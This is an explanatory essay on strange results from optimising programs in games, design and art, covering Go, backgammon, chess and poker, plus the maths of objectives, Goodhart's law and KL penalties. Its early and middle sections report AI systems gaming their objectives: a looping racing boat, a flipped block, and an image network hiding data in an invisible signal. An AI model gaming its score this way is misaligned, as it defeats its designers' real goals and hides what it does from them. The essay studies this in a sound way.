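# Alien results of optimisation in games, design and art

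## What does it mean to call a machine's output alien?

Computer programs that search for the highest score have designed lenses and tables, written dance music, steered the plasma in a fusion reactor and beaten the strongest human players at Go. Some of their results look like nothing a person would have made. An alien output is a move, object or image that departs from what people do, expect, understand or accept. Players and engineers have learned a good deal from some of these outputs and discarded others as useless, and the two kinds can look equally strange at first.

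In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind, played the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the program's 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

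The other case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game on which the research company OpenAI trained a program to score points. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the boat circled in an isolated lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and did not finish the race, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. Both results startled the people watching. Only AlphaGo's was a discovery, because it helped to win the game, as DeepMind wanted, whereas the boat's circling did not help it race, as OpenAI had wanted.

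### How a score turns into behaviour

An optimiser is any procedure that looks for the option that scores highest on some measure, called its objective. The objective may differ from what the designers want, usually because what they want is harder to measure than something close to it. CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets and none for progress round the course, but OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect progress.

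Suppose a team wants a simulated robot with legs to walk. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, suggest an obvious objective: the distance the robot covers before it falls. Evolutionary search starts with many robots whose controllers, the programs that move the legs, are random. The computer runs each robot, measures the distance, discards the worst controllers and copies the best with small random changes, sometimes mixing parts of two parents. Most changes do harm, but each round keeps the few that help, and after many rounds the robots travel much farther than the first ones did.

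Reinforcement learning can train a single controller using what happens within each attempt. The robot tries a movement and receives a reward for going forward or a penalty for falling, and the training procedure then makes the movements that led to reward more likely. The goal is to maximise total reward over the long run, so a movement that reduces reward now can still be worthwhile if it leads to more later.

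A game player learns little from opponents who are far too weak or far too strong. Self-play avoids this problem by matching the system against copies of itself, which improve as it does. AlphaGo first learned from games between human experts, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and used no human games, as Hassabis describes.

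None of these procedures refers to how a person would do the job unless the designers build that in. The walking robot would get the same score for the same distance whether it trotted, hopped or dragged itself on its elbows.

A program can surprise the people who wrote every line of it. Lehman and colleagues point to a well-known result in theoretical computer science that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. They also treat surprise as a gap between what happened and what the experimenter expected. Strangeness also depends on the observer, because whether a move seems strange varies with the person's training and the date. People can mean at least four things when they call a move strange.

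### Improbable, baffling, improper, repellent

An output may be unlikely to come from a person, hard to explain, contrary to a norm, or repellent. People easily confuse these qualities. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo some months before the match in Seoul, combined two of them when he commented on move 37 for Google Arts & Culture. He said that the move went against all conventional teaching and that AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it.

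DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's page on the project, gives odds of one in ten thousand for both AlphaGo's move 37 in game two and Lee Sedol's move 78 in game four, which helped Lee to his only win of the match. A very low probability therefore shows only that a move is rare, and humans also play rare moves. The figure also depends on how accurately the program models human play.

An improbable output can be easy to understand. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, had to follow a trail of nutrients and lost points for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best of them to go one step too far. One organism evolved a step counter, a solution nobody had thought of, and stopped exactly at the end.

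A separate reason to call an output alien is that it is hard to explain. Babak Hodjat tested a system for evolving programs by giving it the task of choosing which of several input signals to pass on. The system produced a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. His team suspected a bug, but when they tested every possible case, the program got them all right. They discovered why only after reading the code closely. The program relied on the order in which the underlying software evaluated its rules, which handled part of the task without extra rules. The example also involves surprise, since the team had thought a program that small was impossible.

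*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner example. CycleGAN, an image-translation method, learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and the maps back into photographs. The maps looked ordinary, yet the network could rebuild the pattern of black dots on a particular roof from a patch of flat grey. Casey Chu and his co-workers found that it had hidden the detail in the map as a signal too faint to see. The only puzzle was how the network did this. Such bafflement often fades with study, so it is a poor guide to any permanent property of the output.

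A human norm is a pattern in how people act or make things that they expect one another to follow, often without saying so. Strong poker players used to keep most of their bets within the size of the pot, the money already at stake in the hand. Libratus, a program that beat top professionals in 2017, sometimes bet many times the pot. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, its developer Noam Brown explains that good players had long ignored such bets because they associated them with bad players, who go all in for no reason. Huge bets were therefore bad form among experts, even though they were neither rare nor hard to understand.

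An output can repel people without being odd in any of these ways. Around 2000, Peter Bentley worked with a group of musicians and developers who evolved dance tracks, scoring them higher the more they sounded like recent number-one hits. A musician chose among the results, and professionals produced them. The distribution contract with Universal Music kept the music's origin secret because the company's chief executive believed that nobody would want to buy computer-generated music. Some of the tracks did well in clubs. The music was designed to sound familiar, so any distaste would have been for its source alone. Lehman and colleagues report only the executive's belief as evidence of such distaste, since the dancers never learned how the music was made.

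Most cases are alien in more than one sense. Move 37 was rare and contrary to teaching, and for a while it was also baffling. Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office, told Dharna and colleagues that he and the others there spent the next hour or two uncertain how the game would unfold. The circling boat is easy to understand once one knows that the targets reappear, but it violates the shared understanding that one enters a race to finish it. We can't judge from either description whether the output was any good.

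### Discovery, exploit and missing constraint

An output is a discovery if people did not know of it and it still succeeds when they judge it by the real goal. Lehman and colleagues similarly define creativity as requiring something both original and effective. The second test is harder to apply, because an output can be effective only at raising the score.

An exploit is a way to score well that depends on a flaw in the objective, the simulator or the opponent. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking the block up and placing it is fairly difficult, and the arm got the reward by flipping the block over so that its bottom face was on top. Krakovna and colleagues use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour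 that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

A missing constraint is a requirement that people took for granted but neither the objective nor the environment enforced. Christian Gagné and his co-workers used evolutionary search to design a system of lenses, and the result was twice as good as two families of designs that an earlier study had identified as likely to be optimal. The design met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Evidently nobody had thought to limit the thickness, because any optical engineer would have known to do so without being told.

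"Discovery" describes an output and "missing constraint" describes the task someone set, so both can apply to the same case. Dharna and colleagues report such a case from a tokamak, a machine for fusion research that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. A controller trained by reinforcement learning kept the plasma stable with coils that the engineers had installed for another purpose. According to Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, the plasma physicists agreed that this was a new control strategy but asked the team never to use it again, because it put a heavy mechanical strain on the machine and they feared that something would break. The team took those coils away from the controller and retrained it. The strategy was a real discovery about what the coils could do, but it failed a requirement for running the reactor that the engineers all knew and had not written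 down.

The verdict can also depend on what the observer wants. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a researcher testing only whether a learning algorithm can raise a score has no reason to mind a loophole, and may even take it as a good sign. The same loophole is a serious problem for someone who needs the blocks stacked. Krakovna and colleagues place move 37 and the flipped block on a single spectrum from correct to faulty specifications, and add that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

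That remark seems too pessimistic about the ends of the spectrum. Anyone can check whether a red block is resting on a blue one, and the rules of Go determine who has won. The remark fits the middle much better, where people find out what they wanted only when they see an output that lacks it.

### Where the cases come from

Much of the evidence on alien outputs consists of stories that researchers tell about their own experiments. Lehman and colleagues say that researchers long shared these stories mainly with each other because a surprise usually meant that an experiment had gone wrong, so they fixed the bug and carried on, and because a feeling of surprise fits badly into a scientific paper. To get the stories into print, the organisers wrote to digital evolution mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they themselves call a "greatest hits" collection.

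By April 2020, Victoria Krakovna and her co-authors had gathered around 60 examples of specification gaming, partly from older lists and partly from other researchers' contributions. Their list includes only cases where the system satisfied the objective as written but not as intended, so it excludes successes like move 37.

The newest collection, by Dharna and colleagues, dates from August 2026 and extends to the rest of machine learning. Its 26 accounts represent the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new accounts from the scientists involved, and ten come from public sources such as interviews and company blogs. The editors mostly chose surprises that arose while people were studying something else, rather than tests staged to see whether a system would misbehave.

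These accounts are good evidence that a given thing can happen, and often of how it happened, but they are no evidence of how often it happens. The 2026 collection's editors put out a call for surprising behaviour, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and also wrote directly to people they believed had a suitable story. The three collections are also not independent. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, who helped organise the first, and Krakovna, who worked on the second, are three of the six people who wrote the third, and the circling boat appears in both the second and the third.

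Lehman and colleagues think that digital evolution probably surprises researchers most often when they select for something other than what they intended. They have long experience and may well be right, but this is an impression. Measuring a rate would require counting the runs that ended in an ordinary gait, an ordinary lens or a dull failure, and nobody submits those. Published research has the opposite bias, because a team that fixes its simulator and reruns the experiment usually publishes only the second result.

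## Why does strong optimisation leave the range of human behaviour?

Anecdotes cannot show how often optimisers produce alien outputs, but some simple mathematics explains why a strong search should produce them. A search is strong when it compares very many options or pushes the score very high. Several mechanisms make its results differ from what people do. Some lead to discoveries and others to errors, and more than one mechanism can be at work in a single case.

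### People have tried few of the options

A Go board has 361 points, so players can place the first four stones in nearly 17 billion different sequences. All the games ever played cover only a tiny fraction of what the rules allow. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Thomas Griffiths (2020) notes that a person has to learn everything from well under a million hours of experience. AlphaGo played several human lifetimes' worth of simulated games.

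Suppose a task has a million possible solutions, and people have tried a thousand of them, chosen without regard to quality. The chance that they have tried the best one is one in a thousand, so a complete search would nearly always end at a solution unfamiliar to them. That solution may be only modestly better than the best they know. If quality follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the best of a thousand solutions averages about 3.2 and the best of a million about 4.9.

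People copy what has worked and vary it a little rather than choosing at random, so they know the options close to their habits well but know little about good solutions that are separated from those habits by many bad ones. Self-play also moves in small steps, but it gets farther largely because it takes so many more of them. David Silver, a leading researcher on AlphaGo, describes it in an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote as a process that stacks small discoveries on top of each other millions of times.

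Whether a system leaves the range of human behaviour also depends on the objective its designers choose. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes objectives based on outcomes from objectives based on actions, such as imitating people. Training a system to imitate people discourages every departure from human behaviour, including useful ones. With an outcome-based objective, designers can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but the system is also free to use extreme means.

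### What the score leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may greatly dislike the result.

A small linear problem shows why. A workshop has 100 hours of labour a week to divide between making tables (x hours) and checking them for splinters (y hours). Each hour of making yields two tables. The manager asks an optimiser to solve:

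maximise 2x, subject to x + y ≤ 100, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

The answer is x = 100 and y = 0. Moving one hour from checking to making always adds two tables, so the optimiser keeps moving hours until none are left for checking. A sensible person might have chosen 85 and 15. The permitted combinations form a triangle, and a linear objective always has a maximum at one of the corners. If the manager then discovers the splinters and demands at least 10 hours of checking, the best corner moves to 90 and 10, and the workshop does only the minimum checking required.

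In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, which all compete for limited resources, but the objective includes only some of them. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimiser could still raise the score by moving resources from an omitted attribute to an included one.

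Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Because attention is limited, the sum of the squares of these four quantities cannot exceed 100. Suppose each starts at 5 and none can fall below 0. An optimiser that maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement will raise both to about 7.1 and cut the other two to 0. Its score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total the designers care about falls from 20 to 14.1.

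Russell's "often" is important because the argument depends on some competition between the variables. If the colour of the tables doesn't affect the labour required, changing it doesn't help the workshop's optimiser, which may leave it as it was. An online reply to Russell, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, adds that his claim is less obvious when the objective is a plausible value rather than a maximum. An order for exactly 150 tables would take 75 hours, and the workshop could still spend the other 25 on checking.

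Another reply, *AGI is likely to be cautious*, argues that extremes are likely only when the system knows its environment perfectly. This is true of some variables. An optimiser unsure whether blunt tools will halt production has a reason to set aside hours for sharpening them, because a halt would mean fewer tables. But uncertainty gives it no reason to look for splinters, which never affect the number of tables. Similarly, thickness probably did not affect the objective that produced the lens more than 20 metres thick.

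### Selection favours errors in the score

A score can include everything people care about and still measure it badly. Suppose score = value + error, where value and error are independent standard normal variables. A computer draws 1,000 options and keeps the one with the highest score. How high is that option's value likely to be?

Suppose each of 1,000 options has a score equal to its true value plus an error, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Variances add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24; a simulation in SAS's *Extreme values* (2019) gave about 3.2. The highest score therefore averages about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), when value and error both average zero,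 an option's expected value is its score multiplied by Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)). The two variances are equal here, so an option that scores 4.6 has an expected value of only 2.3 and an expected error of 2.3.

The errors average zero across all 1,000 options, but the winner's error tends to be positive, because a large positive error helps an option win. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the disappointment that follows when people choose by estimates like these. In one example, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate is right on average, yet the highest estimate averages 0.85.

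This effect favours strange options when people can judge familiar options more accurately than unfamiliar ones. If the example included another 1,000 options, all unfamiliar, with the same spread of value but errors twice as large, the highest-scoring of them would score about 7.2, compared with 4.6 for the highest-scoring familiar option. The search would therefore pick the unfamiliar option, although its expected value is only about 1.4, against 2.3 for the familiar one.

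Economists and computer scientists call the wider problem Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and his co-authors measured it in language models. A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting human judgements is expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its judgements. They then selected answers that scored highly on a small model and checked them against the large one. As the selection became stronger, the large model's score first rose and then fell, which is called over-optimisation.

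Normally distributed errors cannot explain that fall. In the simple calculation, going from 1,000 options to a million raises the winner's score to about 6.9 and its expected value to about 3.4, so stronger selection widens the gap between score and value but still improves the value. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors had a different distribution or that something else also contributed. One possible cause is a relationship that holds among ordinary answers but breaks down among extreme ones. If longer answers tend to be better within the usual range of lengths, a score that rewards length will work until the optimiser produces absurdly long answers.

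Error does the most damage when it is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a huge error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², while value is still normally distributed. An error above 100 then occurs once in 10,000 draws, while a value above 100 has a probability of roughly e^(−5,000). A score of 100 is therefore almost certainly due to a huge error, and is almost no evidence about the value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that under such conditions the expected value of an option falls back to the average of all options as its score rises without limit. The highest-scoring of a billion options could then be worth less than the highest-scoring of a hundred. The paper also proves that the expected value keeps growing if the error is independent of value and has light enough tails, provided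 that value has no upper limit.

### Plans that fit in a human head

An output can also be strange when the score is perfect, because people need plans that divide a problem into parts, set subgoals and reuse solutions they already know. Griffiths traces this need to limits on time, computation and communication, including the fixed capacity of a single brain.

His clearest example is the Rubik's cube. No starting position needs more than 20 moves to solve, but the fastest human solvers use methods that take around 50. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred short sequences and work through intermediate goals, such as finishing one side first. A short booklet can explain the method, whereas the shortest solutions fill a huge lookup table with little structure to learn. A spectator can say what each stage of the human method is for, but the only explanation for a given move in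 a 20-move solution may be that it lies on the shortest route.

Griffiths applies the same reasoning to Go. Experts have called some of the machines' moves alien because they could not identify the goal behind them. A move that satisfies no subgoal can still be the best if it gives a small expected advantage many moves later, and a system with enough computation can choose it for that reason alone.

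Communication matters because people have to teach what they know and cannot copy it directly into another brain. A method that only its inventor can follow is unlikely to outlive the inventor, so what survives in a tradition depends partly on what teachers could explain. Engineers, by contrast, can copy one machine's contents to another without putting any of it into words.

Griffiths argues this from the structure of the problems people face and offers no experiment that isolates the effect. Machines also have limits. No lookup table could hold every Go position, so a program that plays Go has to generalise from the positions it has encountered. But machines need memorable plans less than people do, so their results will sometimes be hard to follow even when they are sound. If a person has to carry out the plan, it needs to be easy to remember. An objective that omits this requirement is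 missing a constraint, and the result may be a 20-move solution that is no use to a contestant who cannot find it.

### A penalty for departing from human behaviour

Designers can hold an optimiser back by charging it for strangeness. They start with a reference policy, π0, which gives the probability that a person would choose each option. They then look for a new policy, π, that solves:

maximise E[r] − β·KL(π‖π0).

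E[r] is the average score, or reward, under the new policy. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It is the sum of π·log(π/π0) over all the options, which is zero when the two policies match and grows when the new policy often chooses things that people rarely do. The number β sets how much this divergence counts against the reward.

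The solution is π* ∝ π0·exp(r/β), which multiplies each human probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If Z is the sum before rescaling, the objective equals β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*, because the divergence is then at its minimum of zero.

Suppose a game player can choose from three moves. People nearly always choose the first, and choose the third once in 10,000 times, the odds DeepMind gives for move 37.

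| Move | Human probability | Win rate | Probability at β = 0.05 | Probability at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.9 | 0.50 | 85.7% | 23.4% |
| Less usual | 0.0999 | 0.52 | 14.2% | 19.2% |
| Rare | 0.0001 | 0.60 | 0.07% | 57.3% |

The rare move starts 9,000 times less likely than the usual one and wins 10 percentage points more often. At a penalty of β = 0.05, that advantage multiplies its relative probability by e², or about 7, which makes little difference. At β = 0.01 the multiplier is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the rare move becomes more likely than the usual one. This fivefold cut in β raises the rare move's probability about 800 times, so a system can go from humanlike to alien over a small range of settings. A move with a human probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the value of β.

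If the 0.60 is a mistake and the rare move really wins 40 per cent of the time, the table stays the same, because the formula contains only the score. At β = 0.01 the player would then win about 45 per cent of games, compared with 56 per cent if the score were right and 50 per cent under the human policy. At β = 0.05 the player would win about 50 per cent in both cases. A β low enough to admit a brilliant move will therefore also admit a bad move that is wrongly given the same score, and only evidence from outside the score can distinguish them.

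Experiments with language models support this to some extent. Gao's team found that the true score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, whatever the penalty for moving away. This penalty worked much like stopping training early, although the team warns that other training settings might have given a different result. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much farther than picking the best of n answers did for a similar gain, so the same KL divergence can reflect different amounts of optimisation under different methods.

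How much freedom to give an optimiser depends on how good its score is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model a system that learns its reward from M comparisons between pairs of answers and whose policy may move no farther than K from a reference policy. They prove that the maximum gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Moving farther than about log M brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the maximum gain by only about 40 per cent, if K is large enough.

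They tested the prediction on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a large model in place of human judges. For their smallest reward models and error-free labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best true score, against 57 per cent for a straight line in M. Log M alone explained 99.0 per cent, so the experiment supports slow growth more firmly than the exact formula.

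The KL penalty can fail completely when scores are heavy-tailed. If a score follows a standard normal distribution under the reference policy, raising its average by 10 requires a KL of at least 50 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). If the score instead exceeds x with probability 1/x², a policy can raise the chance of a score above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. That adds at least 10 to the average but requires a KL of only about 0.00015 nats, because the policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average with an arbitrarily small KL.

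They found little sign of this danger in the reward models they tested. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and even text optimised to score highly gained too little to offset the KL penalty. They caution that future rewards may behave differently, since heavy tails are common in the real world. One remedy is to replace KL with a related measure, the Rényi divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed limit on this divergence prevents the score from being inflated without bound, because extreme rewards then influence the policy less.

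### Where the problem shaped human practice

Strong optimisation can also produce familiar results, because human practice is itself the result of a search. Where people have worked on the same problem for long enough, a machine may find the same answer. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, rediscovered corner openings that people had refined over centuries, though it later dropped some of them. Simulated bodies can develop natural gaits when movement uses up their energy, as it does for animals. This convergence does not extend to arbitrary conventions such as driving on the left, because the physics of driving favours neither side of the road.

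Griffiths's argument also implies that if human habits are good answers to human limits, machines should resemble people most where they work under similar limits. He suggests this could happen in sciences where data are scarce, such as cosmology, and in software that must adapt quickly to each new user. A familiar result from a system that never saw a human example is therefore some evidence that what people do suits the problem itself. An unfamiliar result is weaker evidence that people were wrong, because it could just as easily come from a requirement missing from the objective.

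## Which strange moves in board games and poker proved sound?

The rules of a game settle who has won, so a missing constraint seldom explains a strange move. But a win doesn't show that the move was good, because a program far stronger than its opponent will usually win even after a pointless move or a small mistake. To judge a move, players have to compare it with the usual move in the same position. Backgammon players were among the first to test a machine's ideas this way.

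### A safer opening in backgammon

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a neural network, TD-Gammon, to play backgammon, a race in which each player moves 15 checkers round a board according to the dice. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how the program learned by playing itself, almost at random at first. After each move, it adjusted its estimate of who would win from the previous position to be closer to its estimate for the new one. At the end of the game, it adjusted its estimate towards the actual result. After 1.5 million games, it lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

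With an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, experts conventionally used the 1 to "slot", which means moving a checker alone onto their own five-point, a good place to block the opponent. If the checker survived for a turn, they could add a second one and hold the point. But 15 of the opponent's 36 possible rolls would hit the lone checker and set it back 20 steps. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to separate its two rearmost checkers, which risked much less.

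Players compared the two moves with rollouts, in which a program plays the position out thousands of times after each move, with new dice rolls each time, and averages the results. TD-Gammon's move did better for 4-1 and 5-1, and tournament players largely gave up slotting with those rolls. With 2-1 the two moves came out almost equal, and players later went back to slotting. A rollout can mislead if the program, which plays both sides, handles one kind of position badly. But backgammon programs that other people trained later gave the same result for 4-1 and 5-1, so such a flaw is unlikely to explain it.

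### Move 37

In the second game of the 2016 match, Lee Sedol placed a white stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commentating in English, expected AlphaGo to support its stones in the lower right. AlphaGo instead played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge.

A shoulder hit gives the opponent territory along the edge in return for influence over the centre. Playing it farther from the edge gives away more territory. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver says that Go players learn very young to play it only on the third or fourth line, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a blog post from the day after the game, describes its author's first impression that AlphaGo had played a beginner's move that let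 Lee wall off the whole right side.

That impression did not last, because Lee never built the wall. He felt he had to defend farther up the board, and late in the game AlphaGo pushed him back two rows from where the wall would have stood. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* explains that the shoulder hit linked distant parts of the board, supported several weak groups and prepared later attacks. Kierulf (2016) points out in *AlphaGo Don't Care* that it also helped to make AlphaGo's 15th move work, even though professionals usually save that kind of move for much later.

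Redmond at first thought someone had transmitted the move wrongly. Lee was away from the board at the time and took more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes to reply. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread from the same day, one player passed on a report that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals had laughed at a move, possibly this one. The convention was strong, but a few human players had already gone against it. Another player in the thread replied that the Japanese professional Takemiya had played similar moves on the sixth line and would probably approve.

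### How the search overrode the prediction

Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, traces the estimate of one in 10,000 to just one part of AlphaGo, a network that DeepMind had trained to imitate about 30 million moves by strong players on an online server. AlphaGo used this network to suggest moves worth examining, and a second network, trained on 30 million games of self-play, to estimate the chance of winning from each position. On its own, the first network won only 11 per cent of its games against Pachi, an older Go program.

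The search combined the two networks by running many simulations of how the game might continue. At each step, it picked the move with the highest score, which was the average evaluation of the positions the move had led to so far plus a bonus for moves the search had examined little. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues give the bonus as proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability from the first network and N is the number of times the search has tried the move.

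Suppose two moves keep the same average evaluation and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.0001. The search will try the first about 3,000 times before it tries the second at all, because 0.3/3,000 equals 0.0001. But each further trial shrinks the bonus, so the evaluation increasingly decides which move the search selects. Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that, according to one of the programmers, move 37 had been at the edge of AlphaGo's search until the analysis of variations made it the first choice. The prediction of human play delayed the move but didn't rule it out. A KL penalty would have kept counting against the move however well it did in the simulations.

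### Did move 37 win the game?

Hassabis calls the move decisive, and Silver says the pattern it made eventually won the game. Later engines support a more modest verdict. KataGo is a Go program that learned through self-play and is much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo's preferred line starts with another exchange of moves, then plays the same shoulder hit.

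KataGo's main developer gave more detail in a reply to the online question *What was so great about Move 37*. A recent version of the program's network gives the move a probability of about 25 per cent before any search, 2,500 times what the network that imitated people gave it. Yet KataGo's evaluation of the game hardly changes over that move and the next two or three. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had alternatives about as good. Move 37 was a sound move that few people would have considered, but it did not change the course of the game.

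The developer also doubts that calculation explains it. The position contained no sharp tactics, so choosing the move depended on judging which shapes would be useful 50 or 100 moves later. Programs are extremely good at such judgements, while top professionals still sometimes out-calculate them in tactical fights. Redmond's account from the day after the game is consistent with this. He thought Lee had a good chance until the middle game, when a few slack moves let AlphaGo build a lead.

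KataGo is a strong but imperfect judge. Lantz reports in *Go Lives* that in 2026 the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo beat it by two games to one after receiving a two-stone handicap, worth about one extra move. KataGo's methods descend from AlphaGo's, so the two may share some errors, and it has its own blind spot in certain unusual positions.

Lee's famous move 78 in the fourth game was as improbable as move 37 by DeepMind's figures, and it did far more to decide a game. But it worked only because AlphaGo answered it with a mistake, so Lee's win is little evidence that the move was sound. Go Magic reports that, according to today's much stronger programs, AlphaGo was still comfortably ahead after the move. In the forum discussion *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero*, a player describes letting another strong program, Leela Zero, play both sides from there, and AlphaGo's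 side won.

### Starting without human games

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, so its strangest ideas could not have been variations on human play, as AlphaGo's might have been. Silver and colleagues recorded which joseki, the standard corner sequences, appeared as it trained. After 3 hours it chased captures like a human beginner. After 10 hours it favoured a weak corner move, and after 47 hours its most common sequence was one that professionals also play. It later preferred a variation of that sequence that people had not known.

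Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so this result does not show that human games had held the earlier program back. Silver and colleagues tested the design separately and found that two changes to it each added about 600 Elo points. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

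Two other comparisons better isolate the effect of learning from human games. In the first, the team trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict expert moves. It predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. The second was against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero but also learned from human games and hand-built features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against it.

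These scores measure whole programs, so they do not prove that every corner sequence AlphaGo Zero dropped was bad. It may have dropped some for an advantage too small to matter in games between people. KataGo's developer similarly says that a small lead from the opening matters for the best programs, but that human players make bigger errors later. Strange moves by a strong program can also be mistakes. In Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans*, Redmond describes an inhuman element in games that an earlier AlphaGo played against itself, but suspects that people may still handle a few heavily studied corner sequences better.

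### Giving up pawns

AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess, where players traditionally value a pawn at one point, a knight or bishop at about three, a rook at five and a queen at nine. Strong players sacrifice material, but they normally expect an attack or some other visible return. Silver told MIT Technology Review about a game in which AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row and offered a fifth against Stockfish, then the leading conventional chess program. Stockfish evaluated its own position as easily winning. It judged positions by rules that people had written and tuned, so its evaluations reflected some of their assumptions about what pawns are worth.

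AlphaZero gained mobility in such games. Its pieces moved freely while the opponent's were stuck behind their pawns, and an extra pawn is little use to a player whose rook cannot leave the corner. This advantage may take dozens of moves to matter, which is further ahead than a search can look, so a program needs to recognise its value in advance.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. Critics objected to the time limits and to Stockfish's settings. In a longer match with more usual time controls, which DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. This is good evidence that AlphaZero generally evaluated positions better than Stockfish did at the time. It is weaker evidence that any one sacrifice was sound, since Stockfish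 could have had a good position after the sacrifice and then misplayed it.

### Betting many times the pot

In poker, nobody can judge a bet properly without knowing which other hands the player would have bet the same way. Opponents soon learn to fold if a player makes huge bets only with excellent hands, and to call if the player makes them mostly with poor ones. The set of hands a player would bet the same way is called a range. A balanced range mixes strong hands and bluffs so that the opponent gains nothing by always calling or always folding.

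A simplified final round of poker shows why bet size matters. The pot holds $100. One player has an unbeatable hand a quarter of the time and a worthless one otherwise. The opponent's hand beats only the worthless ones, and the opponent must call or fold when the first player bets. For a bet B into a pot P, the opponent does equally well by calling or folding when bluffs make up B/(P + 2B) of all bets. Bluffing breaks even when the opponent calls with probability P/(P + B).

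| Bet | Share of bluffs among bets | How often the opponent calls | Average gain, balanced range | Average result of betting every hand if the opponent always calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 33.3% | 50% | $37.50 | −$25 |
| $1,000 | 47.6% | 9.1% | $47.73 | −$475 |
| $10,000 | 49.8% | 1.0% | $49.75 | −$4,975 |

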